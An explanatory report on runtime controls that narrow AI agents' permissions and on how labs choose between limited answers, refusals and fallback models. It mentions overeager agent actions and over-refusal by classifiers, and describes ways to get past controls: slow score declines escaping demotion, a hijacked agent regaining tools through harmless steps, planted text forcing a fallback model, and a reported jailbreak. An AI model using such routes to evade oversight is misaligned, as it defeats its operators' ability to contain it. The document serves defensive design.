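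No check catches every harmful action, and the more attempts an agent makes, the more likely one is to get through. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block each tool call. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, the system missed 17 percent of "overeager" actions on Anthropic's own benchmark. If each harmful attempt independently had a 17 percent chance of getting through, an agent that made ten attempts would have an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Stopping the agent after three blocks in a row would cut this to 43 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and overeager actions aren't attacks.

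Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This changes who approves later actions but doesn't remove any permissions.

A company can also restrict an agent before anyone suspects a problem. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, describe a system that learns which tools each type of task needs. In their test, it removed 73 percent of the tools for summarizing tasks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that stricter policies also block harmless edge cases, which is a reason not to make the initial limits as strict as possible, and to tighten them further only when something looks wrong.

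### SafeHarness's falling ceiling

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, built session-level narrowing into the software that runs an agent's loop of model and tool calls. SafeHarness sorts tools into five classes, and its current level determines which classes the agent may use:

| Level | Tools the agent can still use |
|---|---|
| 0 | All tools |
| 1 | All except destructive tools |
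| 2 | Read-only, write and execute tools |
| 3 | Read-only and write tools |
| 4 | Read-only tools |

The level changes as follows:

1. Every three steps, SafeHarness saves a checkpoint of the agent's files and memory.
2. When the agent proposes a call to a permitted tool, fixed rules give the call a risk score from 0 to 1. SafeHarness normally allows calls that score below 0.3 and blocks those that score 0.7 or more.
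3. A second language model rates the calls in between as safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the rating is "unsafe", SafeHarness blocks the call and moves up one level.
4. If the rating is "uncertain", the model judges whether the call came from the user's intent or an attacker's instruction. If it blames an attacker, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the last checkpoint and moves up one level.

As a result, only calls that first looked uncertain can lead to a restored checkpoint. In the published algorithm, a call that scores 0.95 under the fixed rules is blocked without changing the level, although a run of blocks makes the checks on later calls stricter. One of the published examples doesn't match the algorithm, because the level rises from 1 to 2 after three such blocks.

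The order of the levels also suits some agents better than others. After the first confirmed attack, an agent loses only its destructive tools. If the company classes email as a network tool, a hijacked support agent could still send email until the second confirmed attack, and restoring a checkpoint wouldn't recall the emails it had already sent.

SafeHarness automatically moves down one level and relaxes its checks after five safe actions in a row, so an agent at level 4 can regain every tool with 20 safe actions.

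Lin and colleagues tested the system on the first 200 of the 2,000 tasks in Agent-SafetyBench, with no attack and with five types of attack. All the tools were simulated, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the agent had behaved safely. These are the percentages of unsafe behaviour for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode, averaged over all six conditions:

| Agent design | No protection | Safety instructions in the prompt | SafeHarness |
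|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2 | 40.7 | 28.7 |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| Agent that stores skills in memory | 62.0 | 54.2 | 39.2 |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe behavior in every row, but the agents still behaved unsafely in more than a quarter of cases. Written safety instructions alone achieved between a third and 70 percent of the improvement. SafeHarness also reduced the share of tasks on which the agent with a critic responded meaningfully, from 81.5 to 69.5 percent even without an attack.

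These results don't isolate the effect of session-level narrowing, because SafeHarness also filters incoming text, checks each call and verifies tool descriptions. Lin and colleagues didn't test a version with only the checkpoints and levels switched off. The effect of the recovery rule is even less certain. The single agent had at most five steps per task, with one tool call per step in the published algorithm, so an agent caught on its first step would have had four left, one too few to trigger recovery.

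### Containment at Barclays

An earlier design puts more emphasis on the damage that a sudden restriction can cause. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework from researchers at the bank Barclays, give the example of a trading agent that somebody stops partway through its work. It may have made one trade but not the second trade that would have protected the bank against losses on the first. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment:

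- **Monitoring:** The agent keeps working, but MI9 collects more information and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions.
- **Planning:** The agent can finish its current task, but it can't make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
- **Tools:** The agent loses some categories of tool and gets safer or read-only substitutes where possible.
- **Isolation:** The agent moves to an environment where tools return realistic responses but have no outside effects.

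The planning level suits the trading agent, but it would be a mistake for a support agent whose current task an attacker already controls. Isolation stops outside harm immediately, but the agent may then report sending emails that never left the test environment.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8 percent of violations, compared with 94.0 and 68.5 percent for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools. It blocked 58 percent of attempts, while the two combinations blocked 12 and 2 percent. But no real agent kept working under these restrictions, so the test doesn't show whether the four levels limit harm or preserve useful work.

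*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends responding to suspicious behaviour by pausing or simulating the agent's actions, revoking its short-lived credentials and restricting outgoing traffic. It also recommends preserving the session's state for investigators. A system that restores checkpoints, as SafeHarness does, should therefore copy the suspicious files before overwriting them.

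Narrowing one agent's permissions may not be enough if it has passed work to others. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) illustrates this with worked examples, not measurements, in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. If A becomes suspect, the policy can cut C's permissions from read and write to read-only, even though C's credentials haven't changed. A stricter policy could remove both permissions, and a looser one could leave them alone.

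Another gap is that an approval given before permissions are narrowed may still work afterward. Suppose the control system approves an email at 9:00 for delivery at 9:30, then narrows the agent's permissions at 9:15. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles this by numbering each period of authority, which it calls an epoch. Narrowing the permissions starts a new epoch, and the gateway rejects any approval from an earlier one. In a local test, the gateway rejected an old approval, and an unrelated change didn't start a new epoch. The approval went directly to the gateway, so the test didn't cover an action waiting in a queue, like the 9:30 email.

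### Missing a slow decline

A control system can also fail to narrow permissions because it watches for the wrong sign of trouble. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a policy called TRAP that gives an agent a level of authority from 0 to 5. At regular intervals, it computes a readiness score from three ratings between 0 and 1:

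score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

A score below 0.20 supports level 0. The supported level rises by one at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. TRAP then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, TRAP immediately lowers the agent to the level that the new score supports, unless its level is already that low.
2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three intervals in a row, TRAP raises the agent by one level.
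3. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

TRAP reacts to how fast a score falls, so a slow enough decline never lowers an agent's level. If the score of an agent at level 3 drops from 0.56 to 0.26 in one interval, TRAP immediately lowers the agent to level 1. If the score reaches 0.26 by falling 0.03 in each of ten intervals, the agent stays at level 3.

Shihab and colleagues measured this with "excess-authority duration", the number of intervals in which the agent's level was higher than its current score supported. They simulated 100 sequences of ratings, each with a 20-interval period of degraded performance. The drop at the start of this period was either sudden or spread over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They compared TRAP with a fixed policy that never changes the level and a symmetric policy that waits for three consecutive intervals before moving in either direction. Two others applied TRAP's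 rules to trust or risk alone. The table gives the average number of intervals with excess authority, out of 20:

| Policy | Sudden drop | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Trust only | 17.24 | 19.82 | 19.96 | 19.86 |
| Risk only | 4.41 | 7.46 | 10.49 | 15.28 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

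TRAP was the best policy for a sudden drop, but for gradual declines it did about as badly as never changing the level. TRAP's figure improves from 18.92 to 15.89 only because a slower decline takes longer to fall below the agent's level. The symmetric policy took about ten intervals regardless of the speed of the decline. The trust-only and risk-only figures are harder to interpret, because each of those policies responds to one rating, while the measure is based on the combined score.

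An obvious fix is to keep TRAP's immediate response and add a second rule that lowers the level whenever the score stays too low for several intervals. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. Their experiment used synthetic ratings and no AI agent, and its levels had no specific permissions attached. It reveals a flaw in TRAP's rule but doesn't show how often real agents decline slowly.

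### Slow promotion and immediate demotion

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published a similar pattern that lowers permissions for a low score as well as for sudden signs of trouble. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. The score combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency, and determines the agent's tier:

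| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | Can also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | Can execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1. To move up, its score must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the next tier, so an agent needs a score of 76 to enter T3 but stays there until its score falls below 71. The gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving up and down repeatedly.

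An average over 50 actions reacts slowly, though. If the score were a simple average of the scores for each action, an agent with 85 points could take eight actions that scored zero and still be in T3. AWS therefore demotes an agent immediately if its separate safety rating falls below a minimum or the system detects an injected instruction. When the safety rating falls too low, the system also reinstalls the last version of the agent that passed its tests. Operators have an emergency stop that blocks every tool call.

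All of this is AWS's description of how to build such a system with its own products. The company offers the weights and tiers as a starting template and reports no test of whether they reduce harm.

The tiers also apply to an agent's whole record, not just one session. Demoting the agent everywhere makes sense if a bad software update has made it unreliable everywhere. But if one poisoned customer record has misled the support agent, demoting it everywhere would interrupt the work of other employees whose sessions never read that customer record.

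### The cost of a false alarm

Narrowing permissions after a false alarm affects everything the agent does for the rest of the session, whereas wrongly blocking one email only delays that email. Resilient Cyber reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of actions in real use. At that rate, if errors were independent, 55 percent of harmless sessions with 200 actions would contain at least one wrong block. A control system that made the agent read-only after a single block would disrupt all of those sessions.

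Waiting for three blocks in a row makes accidental restrictions much rarer, but not as rare as multiplying the probabilities of the individual blocks would suggest. If a badly written rule blocks a harmless email once, it will probably block the agent's next two attempts too. The control system should count repeated blocks as one piece of evidence if they come from the same rule and the agent is making reasonable corrections. Five emails that gradually narrow down the number of rows a rule allows deserve more suspicion.

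Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. A customer could paste a well-known injection phrase into a delivery note so that a detector restricts the agent, even if the agent would never obey the phrase. In AWS's design, a single match with a known phrase blocks the action and lowers the agent's trust score. The company should be able to remove the suspicious note and check later actions more closely without immediately taking away every useful tool.

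The response should also consider the harm of stopping work. An agent that pages hospital doctors would fail at its main job if it became read-only. It could instead lose access to patient records and outside email but still send standard pages.

### Who may restore permissions

SafeHarness and AWS restore permissions automatically after enough good behaviour. This keeps one mistake from restricting an agent permanently, but a hijacked agent can meet SafeHarness's standard by making five harmless lookups. An agent at level 4 can only read, so those lookups are little evidence of what it will do when it can write again.

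Good behaviour under restriction also doesn't prove that the original cause has gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through experience, notes that a record may show where the system stopped an attack without showing that anyone repaired the affected memory or that the problem won't return. In Lin and colleagues' tests, fake conversation history still led the agent with stored skills to behave unsafely in 56 percent of cases under SafeHarness.

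Human approval can also fail, especially late in a session. Willison, a software developer, describes an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed Claude Code's permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. Hyrax, a software website, reports that the testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89 percent. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

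These results are a reason not to have the employee restore permissions through another routine pop-up. They don't show how well a trained reviewer would do when given time to investigate one unusual case. AWS's *Focus area 4*, a separate guidance page, recommends that governance boards approve changes to agents' capabilities. A board couldn't review every session, but it could decide in advance which permissions may return automatically and which need a person's approval.

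For the support agent, access to order numbers could return automatically after a false alarm. Before restoring outside email, a reviewer should find out why the agent tried to send the spreadsheet, and should remove the hidden instruction. It would then be safer to start a new session from the employee's original request, without the old session's memory. The restored permissions should also stay within a fixed maximum, such as the one Amazon sets for each of its agents, according to TNW's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

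### What a read-only agent can still expose

SafeHarness, MI9 and AWS all treat read-only access as a safer state. It is safer if the main danger is deleting or changing data, but it does much less to protect confidential information, as the support agent's first database query showed. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an agent opens a file and receives customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with an attacker's instructions. The tool that opened the file would still be available at level 4.

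Read-only actions can also send data out. A company might class web search as read-only because it changes no files, but the search text could carry a customer's phone number to an outside server. The agent could also include the number in its reply to the user, which matters if the user is the attacker or an employee who isn't supposed to see that customer's records.

An agent should therefore first lose the permissions that would let it do the most harm. The support agent should lose outside email and web access first, because it could use them to send data out of the company. The control system should then limit the agent's database queries to the orders that the employee asked about and hide the columns with addresses and dates of birth. The agent could keep writing notes on support tickets for longer, provided that outsiders can't read the tickets and staff can undo the changes.

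## How do AI laboratories choose between a limited answer and a refusal?

Even an agent with no tools can do harm through what it writes, for example by explaining how to break into a hospital's network. AI laboratories therefore face the same choice over answers that a control system faces over actions. A model can answer in full, give a limited answer, or refuse. OpenAI has trained models to write the limited answers themselves, while Anthropic also passes some requests to a less capable model. Most published measurements of both methods come from the companies' own tests.

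### One question in two wordings

Laboratories have traditionally trained models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with a question about fireworks. The user asked what battery, wiring and current would ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, and OpenAI's o3 model worked out a full answer. But o3 refused a second prompt that asked for the same information and sounded more like a plan to set something off. The information was equally dangerous both times, but o3 had learned to react to the apparent intent.

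Questions like this are called dual-use because both a professional and an attacker might ask them. They are common in biology and computer security. A model that can only answer or refuse has to either turn away students and researchers or risk helping the occasional attacker.

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. Under the company's revised policy on illicit behaviour, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not give instructions. The one exception is stated intent to do harm. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even the general information it would give somebody else.

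### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the relevant policy, reasons about a request, and chooses among a direct answer, a high-level answer, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. A second model filters out unsafe examples. The model being trained then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the rules well enough to apply them from memory.

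In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation and somewhere in between for a borderline one. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked, but also if it helps indirectly by explaining the problem and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, four answers to the fireworks question might compare like this:

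| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full calculation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance without figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with a few borderline figures | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The general guidance gets a much higher reward than the full calculation or the bare refusal, which is what OpenAI wants. But the formula has a weakness. It multiplies the scores, so extra helpfulness can make up for a mild violation. In the last row, the borderline answer gets a slightly higher reward than the one that follows the policy completely. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximize helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the formula guarantees a zero reward only when the safety score is zero. Zabolotnii's mandatory checks can't offset one another, so they would reject the borderline answer.

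GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, declined to give the fireworks user any currents, battery types or circuit resistances. It referred him to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet. It also offered to draft questions for the supplier and to write the circuit equations with symbols in place of numbers. A licensed technician could fill in the numbers from the data sheet. Anyone else with the data sheet could do the same, but they would get little from GPT-5 that isn't in a physics textbook.

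### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. One pair consisted of GPT-5 Thinking and o3, which differ in much besides their safety training. The other was a pair of test models that OpenAI built to differ only in that respect. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Test model, refusal training | Test model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
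|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which its answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The test models are the better evidence about the training method. They show a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety, but reviewers still rated one in ten answers from models trained with the new method as unsafe or borderline unsafe.

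A language model graded responses to a larger set of about 9,000 prompts. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The effect was again smaller in the controlled pair, where safety was better on dual-use prompts and about the same on the rest. Yuan and colleagues found that safe completions were slightly less safe than refusals on malicious requests for illicit help.

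In the controlled test, helpfulness scores on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain could come from refusals that added safety advice, because the scale defines a bare refusal as a 1 and a refusal with some safety advice as a 2.

The strongest result is that when GPT-5 gives an unsafe answer, it usually reveals less than o3 does. Yuan and colleagues tested both models on 620 prompts related to dangerous biology and had a model grade how harmful each unsafe answer was. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7 percent posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. Narrowing a control system's actions likewise limits the harm from its mistakes.

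These results date from August 2025, and both models are now several generations old. They show that the method can work, but not how often OpenAI's current models give unsafe answers.

### Refusing first and helping afterwards

A limited answer to a harmful request can end up including the harmful part. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) keep the refusal and follow it with an explanation and a safe alternative. They present this as a continuation of safe completions, but it is stricter because the model is meant to decline before it offers anything.

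ALTSTEER also needs no retraining. It changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The method relies on earlier evidence that adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, can push a model towards a certain behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Kwon and colleagues average the activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The difference is the refusal vector.
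2. They ask the model to refuse harmful prompts in two styles, one curt and one with a reason and an alternative. The difference between the averages, minus any overlap with the refusal vector, is the alternative vector.
3. When a new prompt arrives, the software measures how closely its activations point in the direction of the refusal vector, averaged over all the model's layers. It intervenes only if this average is above zero.
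4. As the model writes, the software adds both vectors to its activations, gradually weakening the first and strengthening the second.

For the word or word fragment at position i in an answer of at most T, the strengths are:

refusal strength = R × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = A × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama 3.1, Kwon and colleagues set R to 1.5, A to 1.0 and T to 512. The push towards refusal is stronger at the start, but by position 128 it has fallen to 0.75 and the push towards an alternative has risen to 1.5.

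Tests of the method used four sets of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers. "Leakage" below means the share of unsafe answers among those that offered an alternative.

| Model | Answers offering an alternative | Leakage | Answers offering a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| With the refusal vector only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| With the alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
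| With ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| With ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

On Llama, ALTSTEER made safe alternatives almost three times as common, but unsafe ones rose from about 2 to 13 percent of all answers. Friendlier refusals might justify that increase for a chatbot that mostly receives harmless questions, but not for questions about biological weapons, where one leak could do far more harm than a curt refusal does to an honest user. Leakage was even higher without the refusal vector. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, and ALTSTEER slightly reduced its share of safe ones.

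The intervention also misses some harmful requests. On Llama, the check in step 3 flagged only 76.5 percent of them, although about 96 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Kwon and colleagues chose this setting to protect ordinary use, and Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 74.6 to 74.3 percent. A laboratory more worried about misuse could choose a check that flags more prompts and accept more interference with harmless questions.

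### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic took a different approach when it released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, in June 2026. It added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and answers. If a classifier flags either, an older and less capable model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities would go to Claude Opus 4.8.

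Fable 5 knows how to write a sophisticated attack on a computer system, so a limited answer from it is safe only if it correctly judges what to leave out. Falling back to Opus 4.8 relies less on that judgment, because Opus 4.8 knows less that is dangerous. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with fallback scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers flagged the tasks and Opus 4.8 did them.

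Fallback also adds very little risk compared with a refusal, as long as the user could have asked Opus 4.8 directly. A user whom Fable 5 refuses can copy the question into Opus 4.8 in a few seconds, so passing it on automatically saves honest users that step without giving attackers anything new. This argument would fail if the company sent flagged requests to a model that the user couldn't otherwise reach.

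The destination depends on both the model and the topic. These are the current arrangements in two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
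| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Listed among the fallbacks | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create serious risks. The last row is not entirely clear because Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists no recommended fallback for attempts to extract reasoning, but the help page for Fable describes them as a cause of fallback.

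### The safety margin

A classifier has to draw a line somewhere between dangerous and harmless requests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides them into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block many |
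| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The third row exists because Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers. A weak jailbreak may only get answers to requests within the margin, and those answers would do little harm.

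The margin had its first public test within three days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method only let users get help with routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and several competing models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit.

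Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The episode supports the idea behind fallback, since leaking a capability Opus 4.8 already has matters less than leaking one only Fable 5 has. But the evidence that nothing worse leaked comes mainly from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling its product. The company says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

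### How often the classifiers step in

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The rate varied widely between users, because the company had set the model to fall back to Opus for almost every question about biology. A biologist would have got Opus most of the time, but a programmer might never have noticed the classifiers.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train Fable's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users should now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus, so the company doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

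Both figures count fallbacks, so they don't give the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flagged. Readers also can't tell from the 85 percent fall whether more dangerous requests now get through, although Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1, released in September, than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Opus 5.

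### What users and developers see

Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation so they can reword the request or choose another model.

Fable 5's documentation originally said that the model would give less effective help with requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. After what Willison calls a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologized and made these requests fall back visibly, like requests in the other categories. A researcher given deliberately weakened advice might have spent weeks looking for a fault in her own experiment. This is a more harmful version of the problem with silently changing an agent's tool calls.

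When developers build their own software on these models, a flagged request ends by default in a refusal that usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Developers who turn on fallback to another model can let Anthropic choose it or list up to three themselves. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch, so a crash or an overloaded server never passes a request to a weaker model. If the fallback model itself is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal, so the flagged request fails closed.

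Anthropic also charges for some refusals. When a classifier blocks a request before the model writes anything, the developer pays for it if it concerns biology, frontier language models or extracting reasoning, but not if it concerns cybersecurity. The charge applies even when the classifier blocks a biologist's request by mistake. Anthropic says that false positives are rare in the categories it charges for, and that charging discourages people from testing its safeguards on a large scale.

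### One model with two sets of safeguards

Some requests that are routine for a professional would be dangerous coming from a stranger. For example, a bank may hire a security firm to attack the bank's systems, and the firm's questions could look the same as a criminal's. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission, which neither a better-written answer nor a more accurate classifier can determine.

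Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they have the same knowledge and skills. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has the stricter safeguards. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while selected users have fewer restrictions.

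A laboratory can lift restrictions in one field and keep them in another. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Control systems similarly give agents separate capabilities. The newest model isn't always available with fewer restrictions. A security company that has passed Anthropic's checks can use Opus 5, but not yet Opus 5.5, with looser cybersecurity safeguards.

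A laboratory can also offer the stronger abilities without open-ended access. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Any customer on the Enterprise plan can use it. Because the product limits what customers can ask the model to do, Anthropic doesn't have to vet each of them in the same way.

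Access tiers move part of the risk from the classifier to the vetting process. A criminal who steals a vetted researcher's password would get the researcher's version of the model. Both versions use the same weights, so the public version is only as safe as its safeguards. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would make the model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

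### Why these limits come without a guarantee

When a control system limits every emailed spreadsheet to 300 rows, the limit holds whatever the agent or an attacker writes. None of the laboratories' methods offers a comparable guarantee. Safe-completion training makes harmful detail less likely, but no rule checks each answer for detail the model should have left out. A fallback model's ability does limit what it can explain, but Anthropic has to estimate that limit by testing, and the limit applies only after a classifier has flagged the request.

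Timing can also weaken the limit, because a classifier may flag an answer when the stronger model is partway through writing it. If the software displays text as the model writes it, the user has already seen the first part, and the weaker model continues from there. Developers can avoid this by waiting for the whole answer. Anthropic's software then discards the stronger model's unfinished text, and the weaker model starts again.

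A laboratory also can't easily apply the subset test to an answer, because it can't list everything a reader might do with a paragraph about toxicology the way a control system can list the cells in a spreadsheet. Several harmless paragraphs can also add up to a dangerous set of instructions, just as 40 small emails can leak a whole database. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but it may detect an attack only after the attacker has the answers.

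The classifiers also change over time. A question about a virus that went to Opus in June might get an answer from Fable in September, even if the user asks for the same version of Fable. Anthropic needs to be able to change the classifiers to correct mistakes, but a company that uses the model can't replay an old request and expect the same result. It could with the deterministic rules that some control systems require.

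Switching an agent to another model can create a new risk. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so an attacker could plant text about malware in a customer record to make the support agent fall back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests on one outside benchmark, the model behind Fable 5.1 resisted hidden instructions better than any of its predecessors. The attacker might therefore use one piece of text to switch the agent to a model that is easier to manipulate, and a second to give that model instructions. These documents describe no such attack on Claude, but the way the switch works makes one possible.

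A company can protect itself by applying the same limits to every model. If the switch to Opus happens while Fable is writing a tool call, the developer should discard the unfinished call, as Anthropic's guide recommends. When Opus then proposes an email to the contractor, the control system should check it from scratch, including the number of rows the session has already sent.
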